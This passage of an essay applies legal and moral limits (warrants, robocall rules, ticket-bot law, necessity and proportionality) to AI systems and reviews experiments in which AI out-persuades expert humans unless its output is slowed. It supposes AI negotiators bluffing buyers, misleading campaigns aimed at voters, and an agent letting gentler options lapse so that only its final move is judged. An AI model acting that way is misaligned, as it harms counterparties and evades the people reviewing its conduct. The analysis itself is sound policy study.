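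The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. The majority answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could pick any two hours from a complete archive. They also doubted that a cap in hours would work, asking whether police who were allowed six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30.

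The government also argued that users had agreed to share their locations, but the Supreme Court rejected this too. Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch the service on and had warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often the service would record their position. Anyone who plans to rely on a user's click as informed consent to an AI's conduct should expect the same objection.

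The decision still lets the police use such records, but they generally need a warrant to search for evidence, and a neutral magistrate may issue one only if there is probable cause. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was good enough. In effect, the Court responded to the loss of one supporting condition, the labour of following people, by requiring another, a neutral judge. The same can be done for an AI, since the new condition doesn't have to resemble the lost one. The comparison is imperfect because the police can arrest people and a seller cannot, so there is less reason to protect the old balance between seller and buyer as strictly.

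### Automated calls and AI voices

Anyone may ring a stranger to sell insurance, but a human caller can ring only one person at a time. Congress dealt with machines that make calls mainly by requiring consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars most artificial or prerecorded voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully.

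In January 2024, calls imitating President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. An AI that calls people to sell insurance therefore needs consent that a salesman who dials by hand and speaks for himself generally does not.

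The Act also restricts automatic dialling equipment, but Congress tied this rule to a particular kind of device. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the restriction covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. It does not cover a system that texts thousands of people from a stored list, although the recipients are no better off.

### Buying tickets as fast as one can

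Event tickets are a good worked example because lawmakers have already tried several responses. The permission is narrow. When tickets go on public sale, a buyer may buy as quickly as she can, up to the seller's limit, even though someone slower will miss out. This permission doesn't extend to a shared meal, where a guest who took all the food because she was quickest would be behaving badly.

A fan's permission to buy depends heavily on time and labour, since she can fill in only one order at a time. Her rivals can compete with her because they also type their orders by hand. Everyone can read the purchase limit before joining the sale, and the seller can spot repeat buyers who use the same name.

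Automated buying programs, or bots, removed most of these conditions. Consumerist's *New York Attorney General Calls For Caps On Ticket Resale Prices* (2016) reports that one broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute of their going on sale in December 2014. The limit was four per customer, so the broker needed at least 253 orders, or more than four a second. That day the broker and others bought 15,000 tickets to the band's North American shows, according to ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events*. Free events were affected too, and KPBS (2016) gives the example of tickets to see Pope Francis.

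These programs had very little skill, but they were fast, and brokers could run many copies and make them hard to detect. Consumerist describes two brokers who each bought more than $10 million of tickets between 2013 and 2015, using nearly 250 credit cards in total. A seller who checked each card separately would have mistaken the two brokers for many ordinary customers.

### Choosing among the responses

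Withdrawing a permission is the clearest response, and it makes most sense when the harm is serious and nobody can restore the missing conditions. The law firm Proskauer's *New York Attorney General Unveils Latest Ticket Bot Enforcement Actions* (2017) recounts that New York outlawed ticket bots in 2010, but the law provided only civil remedies and brokers kept using them. In April 2016, six ticket sellers agreed to pay $2.7 million and stop using bots (Morris, 2016). The state increased its penalties that June (New York Attorney General, 2016).

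Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act the same year to stop people evading sellers' purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, did not bring a case under it until 2021. The brokers in that case made $26.1 million in resale revenue, according to The Verge Today's *Ftc ticket scalping bots act first fine*. The settlement included $31.6 million in fines, but the brokers could not afford most of it and were to pay $3.7 million, about a seventh of that revenue. According to the National Consumers League, the FTC's next action under the Act, in 2025, was only its second in nearly a decade. A ban that regulators enforce so rarely probably restrains honest buyers more than brokers.

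A cap keeps most of the permission, and an operator can build it into software, but it fails if it counts the wrong thing. In August 2025 the FTC announced a suit against Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. Samaa TV's *US FTC sues ticket reseller* reports the agency's allegation that the firm and its affiliates used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, despite a limit of six. The average was 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have kept to the limit. A cap on an AI should apply to its operator and count every copy and account the operator controls. Persuasion experiments and speed limits in financial trading provide some evidence on how well caps work.

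Disclosure takes little effort and forbids nothing, but it helps only people who can use the information. A buyer who learns that he is bargaining with an AI can discount what it tells him or ask for a human. Disclosure doesn't help a fan who is racing bots to buy tickets, because knowing about them doesn't make her any faster.

Requiring consent suits cases where the people who bear the loss are easy to identify and can refuse without giving up much, as recipients of automated calls can. It does little to protect ticket buyers, because a venue may agree to sell to a broker in bulk without anyone asking the fans who then can't get tickets.

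Giving the other side the technology too lets weaker parties share its benefits, such as better terms for both sides of a negotiation. But a concert has a fixed number of seats, so if every fan had a bot, they would race faster for the same seats and fans with the best bots would still get them. A lottery would remove the advantage of speed, although anyone with many accounts could enter many times.

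Handing the step to a human works if the permission depended on her judgment or her limited time, and that condition was lost. A magistrate who reads a warrant application supplies judgment, but someone who clicks "confirm" on hundreds of purchases that software has chosen supplies very little. Even real human labour may not be enough. VCPost's *FTC Sues Ticket Broker for Using Fake Accounts* (2025) reports that Key Investment Group has argued that it used employees, not automated systems. If that is true, the firm got past the ticket limits without any capability gap. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* records that a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case in April 2026 because the BOTS Act is not just about bots.

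For tickets, the best limit is probably a cap on how many each operator can buy, with penalties larger than the profit from breaking it. Recent penalties may be too small. Elite Events, a Georgia broker accused of using bots and fake accounts to buy tickets for thousands of events, will pay $300,000, according to Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*.

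Under such a cap, an AI assistant could still buy two seats for its user the moment they went on sale. This follows the principle of least constraint, since brokers who bought hundreds of seats caused the trouble, not fans who bought two. Fans without an assistant would be at a disadvantage, and a seller who wanted to avoid that could hold a lottery with one entry per verified person.

### When to look again

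A fixed review date is easy to administer, but the technology may change long before it arrives. A capability level is tied to the actual reason for the limit, though someone has to measure it. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) shows the problem with leaving a threshold unmeasured. The Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a heat-sensing device at a home, at least while such devices were not in "general public use", but it did not say how common they would have to become. Kerr notes that within a decade people were routinely using simple versions that cost about $50, and it was no longer clear whether the police needed a warrant. A better trigger for the ticket cap would be a number, such as the share of buyers who use AI agents, with a named person or body required to check it each year.

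Kerr and Surden disagree about when to act. Kerr wants courts to wait until a technology and its uses have settled. He thinks the Supreme Court wrongly decided a wiretapping case in 1928, and it took 39 years to change course. He also thinks early rulings discourage legislators from writing more flexible rules. Surden wants policymakers to act before a technology spreads, because people often don't notice they are losing a protection until it is gone. In 2007 he pointed out that little except expense prevented someone from secretly sequencing another person's DNA to look for disease risks. Sequencing has since become far cheaper.

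Kerr's reasons apply mostly to courts, whose precedents are hard to undo. A company can change a limit on its own AI within days, so it loses little by acting early, provided someone actually does the review.

### How the procedure can go wrong

People can invent supporting conditions after the fact. Kerr measures new police powers against "Year Zero", an imaginary time when neither police nor criminals had any tools. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that this is a form of originalism and has all of that method's problems, and that most of Kerr's examples do not strongly support his theory. Blackman (2011), in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article*, reports Greenfield's related complaint that the supposed balance is whatever a very small group of judges perceives it to be, and that society never agreed on it.

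Someone who wants to stop an AI from bluffing could likewise claim that bluffing had always depended on human slowness. The best protection against such invented explanations is evidence that predates the machine. The *Knotts* justices raised the possibility of more sophisticated surveillance in 1983, so their successors did not make up the concern to deal with GPS in 2012. Without such evidence, the next best is a comparison between human cases, like the one between the professional buyer and the teenager.

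A limit can also remain in force after the gap that justified it has closed. In 2016 Google received its first warrant of the kind used against Chatrie, and in 2020 it received more than 11,000. In July 2025 it moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, called the procedure "now-obsolete". The majority's reasoning covers phone location records more generally, so it will still matter, but a detailed rule for that one procedure would have been out of date when the Court announced it. The restriction on automatic diallers has the opposite problem, because mass texting continues with equipment that the definition does not cover. In both cases, a rule about what people do to one another would last longer than one about a device.

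Finally, a restriction may protect established firms more than the public. The company best placed to enforce a cap on ticket purchases may not want to. PYMNTS reports the FTC's allegation that Ticketmaster had flagged Key Investment Group and other brokers by 2018 for using thousands of accounts, but warned internally of a "serious negative economic impact" if it tightened enforcement. The National Consumers League says brokers were reselling tickets on Ticketmaster's own platform. Claims Journal's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits* (2025) reports that Key Investment Group accuses the FTC of trying to use the BOTS Act to close down the entire resale market.

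Bots were only one reason that fans went without tickets. The New York investigation found that, on average, only about 46 per cent of tickets were reserved for the general public, as Fortune's *What New York’s Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016) reports, and a rule against bots does nothing about the rest. Anyone who proposes a limit on AI should say who would profit from it and whether it also binds humans who cause the same harm. If the April 2026 ruling stands, the BOTS Act binds those humans too, so a broker can't escape it by replacing software with staff.

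## What proportionality requires of the stronger side

An AI that keeps a role's permission can still do too much harm when using it. The most precise work on how much harm is too much concerns self-defence and war, where philosophers distinguish necessity from proportionality, which people often confuse. *Necessity* requires using the least harmful means that would achieve a justified aim. *Proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive relative to the good achieved or the harm prevented.

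McMahan explains in *Proportionate Defense* that we judge whether a defensive act is necessary by comparing it with other ways of avoiding the same harm, such as retreat or negotiation, and whether it is proportionate by comparing it with doing nothing and suffering the harm. If a woman can stop a man from viciously pinching her only by killing him, killing him would be necessary but disproportionate, so she has to put up with the pinch.

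An act can also be proportionate but unnecessary. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan imagines soldiers who must disable one enemy before he kills 1,000 of their comrades. They have two equally effective weapons, one that causes an injury that soon heals and one that leaves him in pain for life. The harsher weapon is proportionate, because lifelong pain for one attacker is not excessive when it saves 1,000 innocent people. It is unnecessary only because the soldiers also have the gentler one, so an army without the gentler weapon could permissibly use the harsher one.

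### The two tests as inequalities

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, reduces each of a defender's options to two numbers. For any option *a*:

- *H(a)* is the harm that *a* is expected to inflict.
- *B(a)* is the harm that *a* is expected to prevent, compared with doing nothing, minus any harm the defender suffers in carrying it out.

"Expected" means that one multiplies each possible harm by its probability, using the evidence the defender has at the time. Both numbers are also morally weighted, so an injury to a culpable attacker counts for less than the same injury to a bystander. The tests are then:

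- Proportionality: *H(a) ≤ B(a)*
- Necessity: *H(a) − H(b) ≤ B(a) − B(b)*, for every available option *b* that is less harmful than *a*

An act is proportionate if it prevents at least as much weighted harm as it inflicts. It is necessary if, compared with each gentler option, it prevents at least as much extra harm as it inflicts.

Under a simpler rule, the defender must choose the least harmful option that might work. Lazar rejects this rule using the case of a man who can either disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, or shoot her dead. Disarming her has a 50 per cent chance of saving his life, and shooting her has a 90 per cent chance. The simple rule would require him to disarm her, ignoring the 40-point difference in his chance of survival. Lazar also rejects the opposite rule, that a defender may always take the best proportionate chance, because it would let him kill her just to raise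 his chance from 85 to 90 per cent. Lazar's own test avoids both results, but applying it requires judging how much weight to give each harm.

If option *b* in the necessity test is doing nothing, which normally inflicts no harm and prevents none, the test becomes the proportionality test. Lazar concludes that any option that passes the necessity test also passes the proportionality test, provided the defender has at least one proportionate option. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, likewise treats necessity as a comparative form of proportionality. McMahan keeps the tests separate because he compares only different means to the same end. All three would forbid killing the man who pinches.

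McMahan also distinguishes two kinds of proportionality by who suffers the harm. *Narrow proportionality* covers harm to people who are liable to it, usually because they are responsible for a wrongful threat, and to people who deserve it or have consented to it. *Wide proportionality* covers harm to everyone else. A defender may kill a torturer to stop the torture, even if death is the greater harm, but she may harm an innocent bystander only to prevent something substantially worse. We can represent this roughly by giving the torturer's harm a weight below one and the bystander's a weight above one. These weights leave out a further limit, since McMahan thinks there is also a maximum harm to which anyone can be liable.

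### What greater ability changes

Suppose a man attacks a woman and will certainly injure her seriously unless she stops him. The numbers here are invented. A serious injury to her counts as 100 units of harm, and the same injury to him counts as 50 because he is the attacker.

If she is weak, her only effective response is to hit him on the head. This works nine times in ten and has a 40 per cent risk of seriously injuring him. Its expected harm is 0.40 × 50 = 20 units, and it prevents an expected 0.90 × 100 = 90 units. If she is strong, she can also pin his arms. This works just as often and has a 2 per cent risk of seriously injuring him, so its expected harm is 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit.

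| Defender and option | *H* | *B* | Proportionate? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: blow | 20 | 90 | Yes | Yes, since the only alternative is to do nothing |
| Strong: blow | 20 | 90 | Yes | No, since 19 more units of harm prevent nothing more |
| Strong: restraint | 1 | 90 | Yes | Yes |

The attacker, the threat and the blow are the same in both cases, and so is the proportionality limit of 90 units. The strong woman has a less harmful option, so she may not strike the blow. This is the main reason to expect more restraint from a more capable agent, and it does not depend on any special duty of the strong. Greater ability usually adds less harmful options, and a new option can rule out an old one but can never make a ruled-out option acceptable again.

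Whether she may strike depends on how well restraint works. If restraint succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the blow would prevent 10 more units of harm but add 19, so she would still have to restrain him. If it succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, the blow would prevent 20 more units, and she could strike. An AI therefore has to use a gentler method only if it is good at that particular method, which its general ability alone does not show.

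Greater ability can also lower the proportionality limit. If the woman is so strong that the man has only a 10 per cent chance of injuring her, the blow prevents an expected 9 units of harm instead of 90, so inflicting 20 units is excessive. But the limit stays at 90 if she is defending a child who is still just as vulnerable. An AI's position is usually like the second case, because it acts for a principal who can lose just as much however capable the AI is.

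Greater ability may also add harsher options. A trained fighter can kill with a punch that a weaker person could not throw. She may use that punch only if it prevents enough extra harm to justify the death, as it might when every gentler method is unreliable. So the stronger side can gain permission for a new act and lose permission for an old one.

Knowledge matters as much as strength. In another of Lazar's cases, a man shoots his attacker although a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. He has no way of knowing about the button, so the shooting is necessary on the evidence he has. Lazar adds that a defender who can shoot an attacker dead could almost always disable him instead with a shot in just the right place. Defenders are permitted to kill because they don't know where that place is, so an AI that did know could not justify killing on the same ground.

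It is less clear how hard an agent must look for a gentler option. Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available, and a fast AI could almost always search a little longer. Hurka discusses a similar problem with war as a last resort, quoting Michael Walzer's remark that "we can never reach lastness" because a government can always send another diplomatic note. Hurka would assess each alternative by its chance of success and by how much would be lost if it were tried and failed. An AI could use the same test to decide when to stop searching, which would be when further delay would probably do more harm than a better option would prevent. A human negotiator with an hour to prepare might reasonably stop after considering three offers, but an AI that can compare thousands in that time would have less excuse for missing a better one.

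### How the law treats unequal strength

American self-defence law addresses unequal strength mostly from the weaker side. Lawyers and self-defence instructors use the term *disparity of force* for an advantage in size, strength, numbers or skill that can make an unarmed attacker as dangerous as an armed one. A person usually may not answer fists with a gun, but she may if the disparity gives her good reason to fear death or serious injury. In *State v. Wanrow* (1977), a woman five feet four inches tall, with a cast on her leg and a crutch, had shot an intoxicated man who was six feet two. The Washington Supreme Court agreed that she should have a new trial, partly because the jury instructions had not let jurors take proper account of such differences.

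There is less law on defenders who are the stronger party. American states generally do not require boxers to register their hands as weapons, despite a popular belief, and a trained fighter keeps her right to defend herself. The US territory of Guam does require karate and judo experts to register, and treats an assault in which they use their art as aggravated assault. That rule increases the penalty for unlawful force but does not restrict lawful self-defence. Elsewhere, a jury deciding whether force was reasonable can consider the defender's training, and might well doubt that a champion wrestler had to break a drunk man's jaw.

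Police officers are often stronger than the people they arrest, since they have weapons, training and colleagues. The leading American case is *Graham v. Connor* (1989), which FindLaw reproduces with a summary. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried out of a shop because of the queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Graham briefly passed out. Officers handcuffed him, threw him headfirst into a police car and refused to let him have the orange juice a friend had brought. Graham, who had done nothing wrong, was left with a broken foot and other injuries.

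The Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, without using hindsight or considering the officer's motives. Relevant facts include how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. The Court did not list the officers' own strength, although it affects how much of a threat anyone poses to them.

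This standard is looser than Lazar's necessity test. FLETC's *Part II*, a guide from the centre that trains US federal officers, distinguishes the perfect answer from a range of reasonable ones. It quotes the justices' allowance for "split-second judgments" in tense and uncertain situations. An officer can therefore act lawfully even if a calmer person would have found a gentler way. This leniency depends on the fact that officers think no faster than other people and can be killed if they hesitate. A police robot that could assess a scene in milliseconds and had no life to lose would have a much weaker claim to it. The robot still could not always wait, because bystanders would be in danger.

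The Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned how far back a court should look when judging a police shooting. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes's rented car over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the sill of the moving car and, unable to see inside, fired two shots, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix could reasonably have feared for his life. The justices unanimously held that a court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events.

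The result of the necessity test depends heavily on how much of the lead-up it covers. Felix may have had no gentle option in the last two seconds, but a few seconds earlier he could have stayed on the road. A capable agent usually has its best chance to avoid harm early, when it can foresee trouble that others would miss. If people judge only its final move, it can let the gentler options lapse and then truthfully claim that it had none left. An AI negotiator could do this by withholding an honest offer until an hour before the deadline, when only a bluff would save the sale.

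However, the justices did not decide whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" counts against him. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025) reports that the appeals court ruled for Felix again that September, this time after considering all the circumstances. Taking a longer view of events evidently does not guarantee a stricter judgment. Judge Patrick Higginbotham, who wrote the new opinion, had said in 2024 that he would have found the shooting unreasonable on the full facts. Fomby and Fomby (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue on behalf of Barnes's mother that the new ruling in effect lets police shoot any driver who might flee, and that the judges failed to consider how minor the offence was.

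### The dispute over one-sided war

Soldiers have a far wider permission to kill than police officers. On the usual view, as Hurka describes it, they may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of their own, and necessity forbids only killing that serves no military purpose. Statman (2011), in *Can Wars Be Fought Justly?*, argues that if every killing in war had to pass the necessity test, most fighting would be unjust. He thinks one way to avoid this conclusion is to derive the permission to kill from rules the parties could agree on, a contractualist view that makes the necessity requirement less strict.

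In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that a large enough advantage could destroy the basis of this permission. The essay appeared three years after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which the alliance lost nobody to enemy fire. Kahn holds that because the two sides endanger each other, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are not personally guilty of anything. If one side can kill in complete safety, it can no longer appeal to mutual self-defence. Its operations then resemble policing, and it needs the kind of reason a police officer would need to use force against a particular person. Kahn also fears that an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers will attack civilians instead.

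Bradley Strawser replied in *Moral Predators*, a 2010 article about remotely piloted aircraft. He starts from the principle that nobody should order another person to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve a good aim. He concludes that commanders have a duty to use a remotely piloted aircraft if it can do the same justified job as a crewed one without making the fighting less just. He denies that soldiers with a just cause owe the enemy a fair fight, just as a police officer who wears a bulletproof vest does not owe a robber a fair fight. His defence covers aircraft that people control, but not weapons that choose their own targets.

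In *The Ethics of Asymmetric War* (2006), David Rodin argues for tightening the rules of war for the stronger side. He would require it to be surer that its targets are military and to take more care to spare civilians. He rejects the claim, sometimes made by weaker sides, that they need looser rules because they cannot win by attacking only soldiers.

Kahn and Strawser disagree less than they seem to. Strawser is right that a justified side need not endanger its own people just to be fair. But it still loses the reason for killing that Kahn describes, because someone who is perfectly safe can't say she had to shoot first to save herself. She may still have to shoot to save others. Much of Rodin's position follows from necessity alone, because a crew that nobody can shoot at can often watch a building for another hour to see whether children live there, and waiting is then the less harmful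 option.

Rodin's view is more controversial where the stronger side has already tried every gentler option. If it must hold back even then, the weaker side benefits, whatever it is fighting for. McMahan would start with the justice of each side's aims. He thinks soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, in weak armies as well as strong ones, can rarely satisfy wide proportionality, because they achieve too little good to offset the harm they do to innocent people. He also reports the usual argument for giving both sides the same rules, which is that soldiers who expect to be condemned whatever they do may stop restraining themselves. Strict rules for the stronger side could fail in the same way if following them made it impossible to fight.

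### Lost money, changed beliefs and exposed data

Most roles that companies now give to AI involve no physical violence. The principle of necessity is still fairly easy to apply to them, because it applies whenever there are two ways to reach the same result and one is less harmful. An AI advocate that can persuade an audience with an accurate argument doesn't need a misleading one that works equally well. An AI penetration tester that can prove a flaw by reading one record doesn't need to copy the whole customer database.

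Proportionality is harder to apply because people disagree about which benefits count. McMahan thinks cyber operations that disrupt an economy or spread false political beliefs among civilians must satisfy wide proportionality. But the legal test weighs harm to civilians against military advantage, which such operations may not produce. He also argues that military advantage is worth only as much as the aim it serves. The same seems true of winning a debate or closing a sale. Hurka similarly counts only goods that belong to the just cause, so ending a recession cannot help to justify the killing in a war. By that standard, an AI debater could count a better-informed audience as a benefit, but not the subscriptions its developer sold afterwards.

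A more serious problem with the comparison to self-defence is that most counterparties are not attackers. The buyer of the $80,000 machine threatens nobody, so there is no reason to discount his losses. Whether the bluff harms him depends on what outcome it is compared with. Suppose the machine is worth $100,000 to him. If the bluff makes him pay $95,000, he is $5,000 better off than with no sale, but $10,000 worse off than if the seller had accepted his offer of $85,000.

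McMahan now thinks that no general formula identifies the right comparison. But he rejects comparing a war with whatever the state would otherwise have done, because a state that would otherwise have committed genocide could then justify almost any war. For a similar reason, a seller should not be able to excuse a bluff by saying that she would otherwise have refused to sell. It is fairer to compare the bluff with accepting the buyer's offer, since the deception is what needs justifying. The seller then gains exactly what the buyer loses, so the bluff is disproportionate if his loss counts even slightly more than her gain, as it should if he has done nothing to deserve it.

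This result rules out a human seller's bluff as well as an AI's, so the permission to bluff must rest on something other than a favourable balance of harms in each sale, such as the value of bargaining as a practice or the buyer's consent. If it rests on consent, narrow proportionality applies, because McMahan counts any harm beyond what someone has agreed to as disproportionate in the narrow sense. Boxers, for example, fight in weight classes, so a flyweight who agrees to be punched by another flyweight has not agreed to be punched by a heavyweight.

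The strong defender had to hold back because she had gentler options. In a contest of this kind, the problem is instead that a stronger competitor tends to do more harm with the same move. Suppose a buyer who starts to haggle accepts that bluffing may cost him up to $5,000. On average, bluffs by the seller's human agent cost him $3,000, and bluffs by an AI cost him $12,000. The AI has exceeded his consent even if it used only tactics the human agent would also use. McMahan would allow harm beyond that limit only if it prevented something substantially worse, and a higher price for the seller hardly qualifies.

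Small harms can also add up. If ten thousand copies of an AI each bluff a different buyer out of $200, the buyers lose $2 million in total, though no single buyer loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. That total is not automatically a new objection. McMahan points out that, in simple cases, if every act in a war is proportionate then the whole war is too, because its good and bad effects are the sums of theirs. Likewise, if the benefits of each sale outweigh its harms, the benefits of all ten thousand sales together outweigh their harms.

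Adding up the harms matters when their number grows but the good they achieve does not. McMahan believes that the Falkland Islands belong to Britain, but he thinks the 1982 war would have been disproportionate if Britain had needed to kill 100,000 Argentine soldiers, even if each of them was liable to be killed. He calls this constraint *proportionality in the aggregate*. It would apply to an AI campaign that misled a million voters, because the campaign could still win only one election. Harms can also accumulate on one person. A household that loses $20 on each of 200 automated purchases a year loses $4,000, even if each loss seems too small to argue about.

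Some harms don't add up so simply. Hurka thinks even a million people would not be permitted to kill someone to save themselves from being tickled, though a large enough group might be permitted to break his arm. Lost money is easier to add up. The harm from exposed data can be greater than the sum of the harms from each piece, because two lists that identify nobody separately may identify thousands of people when combined. One copy of an AI may not know what the other copies have taken or revealed, so its operator has to keep track of the total.

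## How far AI out-persuades people, and why

The campaign that misled a million voters was an invented example, but whether a real AI could do the same depends partly on its persuasive power. Researchers can measure this by having AI systems and people argue for the same opinions with the same kind of listener. Probably the most demanding comparison so far is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans it faced. It lost its lead over the best of them only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed.

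### The contest with human experts

In the first three experiments, each listener rated from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. She then discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade her, and rated it again. She wasn't told whether her partner was an AI or a human. The AIs were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

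Ratings can change for reasons other than argument, such as seeing the same question twice, so the researchers had a control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between listeners who faced a persuader and the control group, adjusted for listeners' initial ratings. Results are in percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the 100-point scale.

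The AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points. If the control group finished at an average of 50, similar listeners who had talked to the AI would finish at about 63. Many small shifts or a few large ones could produce that difference, so it doesn't mean that 13 per cent of the listeners changed sides.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
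| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Nine years of competition on average; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers took several steps to help the humans. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which statements everyone would argue, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The top performers in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted listeners' views about one and a half times as much as the debaters did.

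A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 percentage points, for a debater who had received extra coaching, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments. The estimation method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, because someone with only a couple of dozen conversations can score very high by luck. Without that correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone could have produced about 16.

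In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

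This result makes it harder to argue that listeners merely told researchers what they wanted to hear. But in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound. Someone who gives away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus might well refuse to set up a monthly payment.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

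Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by improving the humans and by limiting the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

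The debaters learned to write more and to cite more facts. Their effect of 9.7 percentage points was the largest of any human group, but their improvement over their earlier results was too small to rule out chance. In the same experiment, the AI still led them by 4.1 percentage points.

The researchers limited the AI's *throughput*, how much content an agent produces in a given time. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. This version and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

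The cap reduced the AI's persuasiveness to the level of coached experts, who had spent about sixteen hours preparing, including the coaching. Those experts moved listeners by 9.7 pp, while random laypeople moved them by 4.7 pp. If the capped AI was as persuasive as the experts, it was probably still about twice as persuasive as the laypeople, though the comparison is indirect because the laypeople argued in an earlier experiment. An operator who slows an AI to "human speed" therefore should not assume that an average person could argue as persuasively.

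The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it can't show whether a slow AI that still wrote 294 words would keep its lead, or whether a fast one limited to 55 words would lose it. This matters when choosing a cap, because users may accept short answers much more readily than a wait of a minute and a half.

The chat software may also have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or start typing while the listener was writing. The researchers set these limits to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but acknowledge that a persuader with prepared answers might do better elsewhere.

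Even producing short messages turned out to be awkward. When the researchers told the models to aim for a certain length, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers solved this by changing the instruction every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next day's target is:

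*target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)*

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. This controls the average but lets individual messages run long, which is fine for an experiment. An operator who promises a counterparty short messages would need software that enforces the limit on every message.

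### Why the longer, faster replies worked

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable factual claims it makes. The uncapped AI made about 37 in each conversation and the capped AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far listeners changed their views. It also predicted persuasion better than word count did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference in how persuasive AI and humans were.

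Listeners' ratings of their partners fit this account. The cap lowered their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell only about half as much.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, provides better evidence that facts cause persuasion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues, and randomly gave each AI one of eight instructions. An AI told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Instructions to use moral appeals or "deep canvassing", a conversational method used by human campaigners, did worse than the basic instruction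 to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared most, added only about 0.4 points.

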